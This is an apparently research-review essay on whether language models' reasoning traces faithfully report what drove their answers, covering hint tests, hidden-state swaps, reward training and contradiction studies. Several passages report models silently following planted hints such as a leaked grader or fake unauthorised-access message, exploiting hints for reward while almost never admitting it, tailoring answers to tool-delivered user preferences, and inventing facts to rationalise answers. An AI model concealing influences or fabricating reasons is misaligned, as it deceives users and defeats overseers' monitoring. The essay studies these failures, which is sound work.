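These models are now old, and the gap was already narrower in the larger ones. The results matter mainly because they show that a model's ability to choose an answer can differ from its ability to explain what is wrong with the alternatives.

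### Answering without the question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed 12 models the answer options but not the question. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, which range from grade-school science to graduate-level subjects. On ARC, where random guessing would score about 25%, GPT-5 chose the right option 55.7% of the time.

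Researchers usually take such results as a sign that a benchmark contains accidental clues, such as a right answer that is longer than the others. Balepur and colleagues used the traces to look for other explanations. When the question was hidden, writing a trace raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When the question was visible, it raised accuracy in 25 or 27 (the paper gives both numbers). More reasoning effort made traces longer but hardly improved accuracy without the question.

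One author read 180 of these traces on ARC questions, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3, and sorted what the models wrote into five strategies: recalling facts, eliminating inaccurate options, naming patterns among the options, guessing the missing question, and relying on shallow cues such as which number looked "messiest". When eliminating options, one model wrote, "Spiders eat insects, not grass, and rabbits eat plants, not mice."

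A second author labelled 20 of the traces independently, and the two agreed 93% of the time. Since 93% of 20 isn't a whole number, they must have counted agreement on something smaller than whole traces, probably individual labels. The paper doesn't report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so the 93% may be inflated. Twenty traces are also too few to show how reliable the elimination label is on its own.

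The eliminations didn't predict correct answers. In a regression on the ARC traces, the odds of a correct answer were 1.29 times as high when the trace contained an elimination, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 1.91, so the data fit anything from a slight disadvantage to a considerable advantage. The estimated effect was smaller on MMLU. Shallow cues, by contrast, were associated with wrong answers on ARC.

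The label for guessing the question has better support because the researchers could compare each guess with the real question. They made no comparable check of the eliminations. On ARC, a model's guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

The researchers tested the traces' faithfulness in three ways before relying on them. A useful way to judge these tests is by whether a post-hoc rationalisation would also pass them.

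| Test | Result | Would a post-hoc rationalisation pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model usually keep its answer when it also writes a trace? | Yes, far more often than chance | Yes, because the answer was already settled |
| Can GPT-5 tell from the trace which option the model chose? | Yes, over 90% of the time | Yes, if it argues for the chosen option |
| When the researchers alter the options, does the model change its answer or mention the alteration? | Always | Yes, if it mentions the alteration |

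The first test's result could even be evidence against the traces, because a model that always gives the same answer with and without a trace may not need the trace. The second test would detect a trace that argues for B before the model answers C. But many traces name the chosen option near the end, which makes GPT-5's task easy.

The third test, the most demanding, is a mild version of planting a cue and checking whether the model admits using it. The researchers altered 42 ARC items that the three models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They duplicated the right option, added a synonym for it, replaced an option with nonsense, or made the right option false. In one case, the options became a proton, a neutron, an electron and an electron. The model wrote that two options were identical, suggested that the repetition might point to the intended answer, and picked the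 first of the two.

These alterations were hard for a model to overlook, and mentioning a duplicate doesn't prove that the rest of the trace is accurate. Models also passed if they changed their answer without mentioning the alteration. With a sample of only 42 questions, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7% even if every question is a pass.

Together, the tests rule out traces that contradict the answer or conceal an obvious oddity in the options, but they don't show that a model rejected an option for the reason it wrote down. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness is hard to prove and treat the traces as "soft evidence" of how a model might have succeeded.

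One of their examples shows how to use such a clue. A question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine and wrote that the other things belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct but belongs in a kitchen, and Gemini switched to the glass bottle.

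This nearly removes the stated reason, and the result fits the trace. But it is only one question, and the researchers changed the option itself, so Gemini may have had other reasons for preferring an engine to a stove. Still, the trace suggested a specific flaw in the question that an experiment could then check.

Some eliminations come too late in the trace to have produced the answer. In traces written with the question visible, the researchers found that models often solved the problem first and then remarked on the options. In a question about a turtle's speed, for example, a model noted that some of the speeds were too fast to be plausible. An annotator could reasonably mark this remark as an elimination, and it might well be a good reason to reject those options, but the model had already worked out the answer.

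### Support and elimination inside the model

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference in a model's hidden states between choosing options and eliminating them. They wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts. Both prompts asked the model to reason step by step, but one then asked it to pick out the correct options and the other the wrong ones. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B on 17 subjects from MMLU and on a set of Chinese medical exam questions.

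The researchers ended each prompt with a new token that had never appeared in the models' training data. Like a filler dot, the token has no meaning of its own, but the models still compute a hidden state for it that depends on everything earlier in the prompt. The researchers padded the instructions to equal length so that the token always had the same position.

The hidden states for the two kinds of prompt were mixed together in the early layers and clearly separate in the middle ones. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the separation largely disappeared. Using 50 training questions, they found the clearest separation in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen and layers 21 to 40 of GLM.

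The swap itself has three steps. The researchers run the elimination prompt for a question and save the added token's hidden state in each of the chosen layers. They then run the support prompt for the same question and overwrite the token's hidden state in those layers with the saved one. Finally, they let the model write its reasoning and answer as usual. They also do the reverse. In symbols,

s⁽ᵏ⁾(support, q) ← s⁽ᵏ⁾(elimination, q)

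where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the token's hidden state after layer k, and q is the question. The text of the prompt stays the same.

To measure agreement, they used the Jaccard index:

J = (questions right under both prompts) / (questions right under at least one prompt)

If the model answers 70 questions correctly with each prompt, and 60 of those questions are the same, J is 60/80, or 75%. The table shows the results before and after the swap, as percentages.

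| Model and questions | Accuracy, support prompt | Accuracy, elimination prompt | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 |
| Qwen, medical | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 |
| GLM, medical | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 |

Before the swap, the elimination prompt was at most about three points worse than the support prompt, and for GLM on MMLU it was better. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger often saw much larger gaps in 2023, though on different tasks.

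The swap improved every figure slightly, raising accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 points and the Jaccard index by 1.2 to 5.3 points. These gains aren't independent, because the index leaves out questions that the model gets wrong under both prompts and tends to rise with accuracy. For example, if accuracy rose from 70% to 73% under both prompts, and success under one were unrelated to success under the other, the index would still rise from about 54% to 57%.

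The scoring method may also have contributed. Gao and colleagues ran two wordings of each prompt and counted a question as right only if the model answered correctly both times. A swap that made the model less sensitive to wording would raise the score even if its answers were no better on average. On the medical questions, they also combined the votes from both kinds of prompt without any swap. This scored 80.2% for Qwen and 78.9% for GLM, compared with 81.6% and 79.5% for the same number of swapped runs. Most of the benefit thus comes from asking the question both ways.

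The controls are better evidence that the hidden state matters. Replacing it with zeros or random numbers changed the output much more than the swap did, while swapping the state of the last ordinary token changed very little. After the real swap, the number of wrong options the models named also rose more often than it fell.

These results concern only the framing of the prompt. The hidden states differ because one prompt asks for correct options and the other for wrong ones, and swapping them shows that this difference can affect the answer. The researchers didn't change the reason given for eliminating any option or check whether that reason was true. In the missing-file question, swapping the states wouldn't show whether the model rejected Ben because he was abroad.

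It is also unclear what the swapped state contains. If it contained the whole instruction to look for wrong options, inserting it into the support prompt should have lowered accuracy by making the model name wrong options as correct. The original instruction is still in the prompt, so the state may contain only part of the difference between the two tasks.

### Counting eliminations after training

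A developer might want a model to consider and reject alternatives more often. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, found that this can happen without a reward for elimination. They trained models in abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for a set of observations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient. Their reward for each attempt is

R = (r_cor + r_cov + r_dir) / 3

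The first term, r_cor, is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second, r_cov, is the share of details in the observations that the trace connects to the chosen explanation. The third, r_dir, is 1 if the trace goes from the evidence to the explanation, 0 if it assumes the explanation and then checks it against the evidence, and 0.5 if it mixes the two. An LLM judge assigns r_cov and r_dir. A right answer whose trace covers two of four details and mixes the two directions gets (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.67.

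The researchers chose coverage and direction because both apply to all their training tasks and are harder to inflate with padding or hedging than the alternatives. They measured five other features of the traces without rewarding them, including one they call differential elimination.

For this measure, a second LLM judge lists each place where the trace gives a specific reason for ruling out an alternative. Just stating that option B is wrong doesn't count, and neither does repeating an earlier elimination without a new reason. If a model wrote, "Ann has no key, Ben was abroad, and Dev is clearly wrong, so it must be Carla," the score would be 2, because the model gave no reason for rejecting Dev.

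The table shows the averages for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model over ten datasets that the researchers hadn't used in training.

| Feature of the trace | Rewarded? | Before training | Trained on correctness only | Trained on the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the evidence | Yes | 33.1% | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Direction of reasoning | Yes | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Eliminations | No | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
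| Backtracking | No | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Exploring several explanations | No | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Appeals to what is typical | No | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | No | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |

Across four models and 11 new tasks, training with the full reward also raised accuracy by an average of 7.4 points over the original models and 2.7 points over training on correctness alone.

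In one of the paper's examples, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling, and the model must decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. The model trained only on correctness invented a star reflected in the water. The model trained on the full reward produced a better trace, writing that Brad would have been looking up at the sky if he had wished on a star, but he was looking into the fountain.

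That elimination works by assuming an explanation and checking it against the evidence. Arguments of this common kind lower the direction score but add to the elimination count, which explicitly includes them. Both measures still went up.

The increase could simply come from the model writing more about each problem, because the judge counts eliminations per trace, not per word. Consistent with this, eliminations, backtracking and expressions of uncertainty all rose by about 60% compared with the original model. The average also combines tasks with different numbers of options. One elimination is enough to answer the question about Brad, but would leave three suspects in the missing-file question.

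Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements may be partly circular, since LLM judges scored the traces both during and after training, and they say people should check the scores. Using different models as the two judges reduces this problem a little, but both judges saw only text, as did the annotators who labeled skills. To test whether the additional eliminations are connected to the model's choices, the researchers could take questions like the one about Brad, change the fact that the elimination depends on, and see whether the model becomes more likely to choose the rejected explanation, both before and after training.

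## Planting a hint and checking whether the trace admits it

When a model writes that it rejected Ben because he was abroad, nobody knows for certain what else might have affected its decision. Researchers can avoid this problem by introducing an influence they know about. They add a hint to a question, check that it changes the model's answer, and then look for the hint in the trace. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, it has left out something that affected the answer.

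### How the test works

The model correctly answers the missing-file question with Carla. A researcher asks it again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is Ben. If the model still answers Carla, the researcher sets the case aside. If it switches to Ben, the researcher reads the new trace. The trace acknowledges the hint if it includes the professor's opinion as a reason, but not if it includes an argument that Ben could have flown home early without mentioning the professor.

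If H answers switch to the hinted option and A of their traces acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgement rate is A / H.

Models also change their answers for no particular reason, because they usually choose tokens partly at random. When such a change happens to land on the hinted option, the trace has no influence to report, but the test still counts it as silent. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, correct for this by assuming that accidental switches fall evenly on all the other options. Suppose each question has n options, and O answers switch to an option that is neither the original answer nor the hinted one. Then about O / (n − 2) of the switches to the hinted option are accidental, and

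corrected rate = A / (H − O / (n − 2))

For example, out of 1,000 four-option questions, 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 60 switch to one of the two remaining options. Of the traces for the 100 switches to the hinted option, 28 acknowledge the hint, so the uncorrected rate is 28%. The remaining options received about 30 accidental switches each, so about 30 of the switches to the hinted option were probably accidental too. That leaves about 70 switches caused by the hint, and the corrected rate is 28 / 70, or 40%.

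When the hint is correct, a switch to the hinted answer doesn't show that the model used the hint, because a model that got a question wrong may well get it right on a second try. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, without hints, on 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Llama model retried the problems on which a hint had supposedly changed its answer, this time without the hint, and solved 59% of them.

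*CRoS* (2026) uses a better design. It gives only wrong hints, and only on questions the model first answered correctly. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

Even a well-designed test covers only a minority of cases, because most hints don't change the answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answers despite a misleading hint 67% to 76% of the time. Many of those traces also didn't mention the hint, but that omission is harder to interpret because a hint that didn't change the answer may not have been worth mentioning.

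### From biased prompts to six kinds of hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a bias to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The bias changed the models' answers, but their traces rarely contained any mention of it.

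The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the question affected the answer only through the trace, traces that are alike should lead to the same answer. Turpin and colleagues compared cases in which no trace mentioned the bias, yet the answers differed with the bias. But the traces could differ in every other respect, so the bias may have changed the answers by changing the argument that the model wrote.

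Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models trained to reason were more likely to describe a cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. They also found some evidence that training with reward models, which score how good a response looks, makes models less likely to admit an influence.

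Chen and colleagues then tested reasoning models with six types of hint on questions from GPQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The wording below follows a later replication, Redwood Research's *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026).

| Hint type | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user thinks the answer is X |
| Consistency | An earlier reply, presented as the model's own, gives X |
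| Visual marker | A black square marks the right option in ten examples, and then marks X |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list X as the answer |
| Leaked grader | A piece of checking code accepts only X |
| Unauthorised access | A message tells the model that it has broken into the system and that X is correct |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reviews these results, reports that traces that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

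Chen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers. The acknowledgement rate rose a little at first, then levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This makes sense if the reward depends only on the answer, because a model gets the same reward whether or not it admits using a hint. Training of this kind may avoid pressuring the model to make its trace look good, as Korbak and colleagues argue, but it gives the model no reason to mention everything it used.

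### Twelve open models and three judges

Chen and colleagues reported on only a few models, so Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. The hints were always wrong, and they changed the answer in 10,276 text-based cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

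A simple keyword count found words that referred to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. However, the prompt asked the model to select one option, and a reply that just names an option has little room to explain the choice. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model was hiding the references to a hint, though it does show that anyone who reads only the final answer will miss most of them.

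DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, and the hosted model may have changed since the earlier study. The rate also depends on how the traces are scored. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A list of 38 text patterns gave an overall rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to review the traces that the patterns missed raised it to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 alone judged every trace, the rate was 69.7%.

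The disagreement was concentrated in two types of hint.

| Hint type | Patterns plus panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3 | 53.9 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6 | 35.5 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4 | 69.9 | 0.36 |
| Leaked grader | 80.6 | 77.7 | 0.42 |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4 | 79.4 | 0.35 |

The text patterns count any mention of the hint, while Sonnet was used to judge whether the model relied on it. A trace that mentions that a professor favours B, then argues for B on other grounds, passes the first test and probably fails the second. Among the sycophancy cases, 883 passed only the first test and 2 passed only the second. The choice of test also changes how the models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 by patterns and panel but seventh by Sonnet.

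Both standards have drawbacks. A bare mention of the hint is enough to alert someone checking for outside influence, but not enough to explain why the model chose B. Judges who look for reliance on the hint, however, have to guess from the text what the model would have answered without it, and their guesses differ.

In a DeepSeek-R1 example from Redwood, a law question describes a buyer who wants to enforce an oral price that contradicts the written contract, and the question's metadata lists B as the answer. In its trace, the model works through the relevant rule, reaches B and adds, "The metadata says answer is B, so that confirms." Claude 3 Opus judged that the model had relied on the hint, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it hadn't. Overall, the older judge gave DeepSeek-R1 a much lower rate than the newer one did, close to the rate that Chen and colleagues had published. Part of the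 gap between 39% in one study and 75% in another therefore comes from using different judges.

### Right hints and wrong hints

Anthropic stopped relying on hint tests in 2025. The reports published with its newer models said that they no longer used such hints often enough for the results to mean much. Redwood tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 series, and found that all of them still followed hints, though newer Claude models did so less than the older ones that Chen and colleagues had tested. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely acknowledged them. For those and most other recent closed models, outsiders can see only a summary of the trace, so the summary may have dropped the acknowledgement. (An automated research system ran Redwood's experiments, and the person who directed it is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.)

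All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Some of the difference comes from cases where a model solved the problem itself on the second try, so the hint had not influenced it. Redwood therefore asked each question that a model had got wrong several more times without the hint, and dropped any it got right at least once. This removed about 41% of the questions and reduced the median difference to 19 points, but every model still acknowledged wrong hints more often.

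Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a much larger difference on 445 logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time and helpful hints less than 2% of the time. The helpful hints still affected its reasoning, since it rechecked its answers significantly less often when given one.

A likely reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, and the model deals with much of that conflict in writing. When the hint is right, there is no conflict, so the model need not mention it. If so, the traces are least informative when a model has taken a shortcut to a correct answer, which is also when a reader has the least reason to be suspicious. A test that uses only wrong hints gives cleaner results, but it will probably overstate how often models acknowledge hints in general.

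### Preferences that arrive through a tool

In all of these tests, the hint is part of the prompt. A model working as an agent also uses software tools to fetch emails, notes and web pages, any of which can influence it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built a test called FACE-Eval to compare hints in the prompt with hints in the material a model fetches.

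Each scenario asks for a judgment on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue shows which side the user prefers. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The researchers wrote the tool call themselves, so the model never chose to look anything up.

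A judge model then checks whether the trace states a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is stricter than asking whether it mentions the cue. Two rates matter here. The cue-following rate (CFR) is the share of answers that take the user's side, and the verbalised commitment rate (VCR) is the share of those answers whose traces state the decision. The share of all answers that follow the cue without saying so is

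UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

where UAR stands for unverbalised adoption rate. If 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and 30 of their traces state the decision, VCR is 0.6 and UAR is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, although OLMo seldom followed cues from tools. UAR was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tool results on every model. The models also stated the decision less often when given raw material than when given a summary, even when they had rated the two about equally clear.

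A second judge gave higher rates for every model but found the same pattern. A more serious concern is that some answers will match the user's preference by chance, since there are only two sides to take, and Gema and colleagues don't subtract an estimate of how many. They did leave out scenarios in which the model took a firm position without any cue. But if a preference that arrives through a tool has less effect on models' answers, more of the matches will be accidental, and the traces will contain fewer stated decisions for that reason alone. This could explain part of the difference between the two routes.

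Instructions did little to close the gap in UAR. Telling models to say where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. In some cases it narrowed only because models acknowledged cues in the user's message less often. Telling models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect tailored answers. Given the prompt, the trace and the final answer, it reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. Including the trace raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and had no detectable effect when the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, did slightly better with the trace in both cases.

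### Contradictions without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might handle them differently from influences in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unacknowledged influences without planting hints. They asked models whether Lota, in Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota, so one answer should be yes and the other no.

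They wrote 7,400 such pairs about places, books, films and other subjects, and sampled ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions, so that at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no across the whole group of similar questions, by at least 5 percentage points.
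- The question it did worse on was one where the correct answer went against that leaning.

The last two conditions help to separate a general bias from confusion about a single fact.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, 19.6% of pairs met the conditions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1. (Another version reports lower rates.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget had the lowest rate, 3.2%, and a larger budget raised it. With the small budget, the model often declined to answer because it lacked the information, while with the larger one it sometimes invented a reason to say yes or no.

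In one pair of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films. It answered yes 25 times out of 25 to one version of the question and 23 times out of 25 to the reverse, and it changed the date it gave for *Puratchikkaaran* to fit each answer. Further checks showed that it had not learned when the film came out.

Arcuschin and colleagues call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation: the model leans towards yes because of how the question is worded, then writes reasons to match. They acknowledge that a change of wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts, which then determine the answer, in which case the trace would be wrong but faithful. Their evidence against this is that some facts stayed fixed while others changed to suit the answer, and that the model's internal states partly predicted the bias before any reasoning appeared.

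Some contradictions fit the label better than others. The researchers read 227 of the pairs and sorted them by what had gone wrong. For most models, altered facts were the most common pattern. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, 84.4% of the pairs they read contained "answer flipping", in which the model gave the same reasoning both times but failed to reverse its yes-or-no answer. This may be a bias affecting the final answer or a simple mistake, but the model didn't make up the reasoning to support the answer.

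The method can also catch only influences that lead to contradictions. If a model leans towards yes and yes is correct, the trace may be just as much a rationalisation, but the answers won't show it.

### Whether silence makes a trace unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's answer depends on more internal operations than any readable text could list. A trace that leaves out the hint may still accurately describe other things that influenced the answer.

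Zaman and Srivastava's title is a reply to an earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), who argue that traces aren't enough to explain a model without further verification. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because Barez and colleagues still recommend traces for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful.

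Zaman and Srivastava repeated the usual test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the traces didn't mention the hint. They then offered three kinds of evidence that those traces weren't worthless. For one, they replaced each of those traces with three dots. This often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint, so the model had been using the text.

For another, they sampled many traces for each question and asked how likely it was that at least one of k would mention the hint. If n sampled answers switch to the hinted option and c of their traces mention the hint, this is

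faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With four switched answers, one of which mentions the hint, the chance that a random pair includes it is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. For Gemma-3-4B and a hint from a Stanford professor, the figure was close to 90% with 16 traces. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because a model that truly concealed the hint would go on concealing it however many times it answered.

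This helps less than it seems to, because a user normally sees only one trace. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of 16 will mention it (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but an 87% chance that the one the user sees will not. The chance of at least one mention also hardly rose for the metadata and visual hints on the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take that contrast as a sign that the measure separates incomplete traces from unfaithful ones, but hints that models almost never mention would produce a flat line whether the traces were incomplete or unfaithful.

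The third kind of evidence bears more directly on how the hint works. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given a question x and a trace c. Adding the hint gives a new question, xₕ, and a new trace, cₕ. The hint can raise the probability directly or by way of the trace:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and trace. The probability rises to 0.30 when the researcher adds the hint but keeps the original trace, and to 0.35 when the researcher removes the hint but keeps the trace the model wrote with it. The hint's direct effect is then 0.20, and its indirect effect, through the trace, is 0.25. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero on every task and small model, even though the traces didn't mention the professor.

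So the silent traces did carry some of the hint's influence. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that such traces are often not pure rationalisations. Researchers can examine this by tracking how each step changes the likely answer. But a rationalisation could pass this test too. If a model settles on Ben because of the professor and then writes a persuasive argument against Carla, anyone who reads the argument, including the model, becomes more likely to answer Ben. An indirect effect therefore shows that the argument can influence the answer, but not that the model first reached Ben through it. Models do sometimes start from the hinted answer, and Anthropic's researchers have observed Claude 3.5 Haiku working backward from one internally.

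Their judge was also weak. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but mentions of the hint were rare. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava reran their test with dots and their test that makes the model unlearn single steps, using traces that contained none of the hint's words, and got similar results.

Their main objection stands despite these problems. When a model answers consistently without a hint but switches to a wrong answer with one, a trace that doesn't mention the hint has almost certainly left out a real influence, so it can't be relied on as a complete record of what affected the answer. The omission doesn't show that the other steps are false or had no effect on the answer, just as mentioning the professor wouldn't show that those steps are reliable.

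A method can also raise the acknowledgement rate without making the model any better at describing what influenced it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a program that removes the hint whenever the explanation doesn't credit it, then asks the question again. The model then gives its original answer, which no longer counts as a switch. All remaining switches are acknowledged, so the rate is provably 100%, provided that the check for acknowledgements is accurate and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. This is still a sensible way to stop hidden influences of a known kind.

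### Hints that take work to use

A model can process a hint like "the answer is B" in a single pass, without writing anything, so METR argues that there is no strong reason to expect the trace to mention it. There is more reason to expect a mention when the hint takes several steps to decode, because the model needs the trace to work it out.

To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. A simple one states the answer. In a harder one, a line of code gives the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 3. METR measured how often each model could decode a clue when it had to reply immediately. METR classed a clue as trivial for a model that succeeded at least 99% of the time, and as requiring a trace for a model that succeeded no more than 1% of the time. The three types of clue that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model.

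The questions were hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which a model can't easily guess. METR removed any problem that the model solved in ten attempts without the clue, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue.

METR used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, and models often failed it, even with difficult clues. The relaxed one requires only that the trace show every major step of decoding the clue. METR found only three traces that plausibly failed the relaxed test, out of 21,272 with clues that required written reasoning.

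The relaxed definition is lenient enough to pass a trace that gives a false account of where its numbers came from. In METR's invented example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. This trace passes because it includes all the arithmetic. The result therefore supports the claim that complex work shows up in the trace, but not that the trace accurately reports why the model does that work.

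A trace may show enough of the work for a monitor to detect that a model used a clue, even if the trace doesn't mention it. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. It did about as well with trivial clues, even though the traces in those cases were often unfaithful. Part of the reason may be that METR gave clues only on problems the model couldn't solve on its own. A right answer without a proper derivation is then suspicious, whether or not the trace mentions a clue. A monitor would have less evidence on problems the model could have solved anyway.

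METR also had to tell the models firmly to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. A model following such an instruction may be more open about using a clue than one taking a shortcut unasked. But *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires* reports a similar pattern across 11 models from six families. The models silently followed simple hints at well above the baseline rate, and complex hints at close to that rate.

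METR expects traces to miss simple influences, such as a wish to agree with the user or an applicant's ethnicity when a model screens CVs. Most of the hints in the studies by Young and by Chen and colleagues are of this simple kind. The low acknowledgement rates are good evidence that a model can be biased in this way even when its trace shows no sign of it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model could carry out a long calculation or a complicated plan without writing any of it down.

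## Cutting and editing the trace to see whether the answer changes

In a hint test, researchers change the question and check whether the trace mentions the change. They can also keep the question fixed, cut or edit the trace, and see whether the answer changes. This second test works on any question and tests more directly whether the model uses what it has written.

### Four tests

Most of this work follows *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks and sampled 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences. The researchers ran four tests, each checking for one way a trace can mislead.

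To test whether the trace is a post-hoc rationalisation, researchers cut it off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer with no trace as with the full one, it didn't need the trace to reach that answer.

Another way to check this is to insert a mistake. Another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model then wrote the rest of the trace afresh and answered. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. (The paper describes this as picking the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer.) The edit changed the answer, so the model wasn't ignoring its trace.

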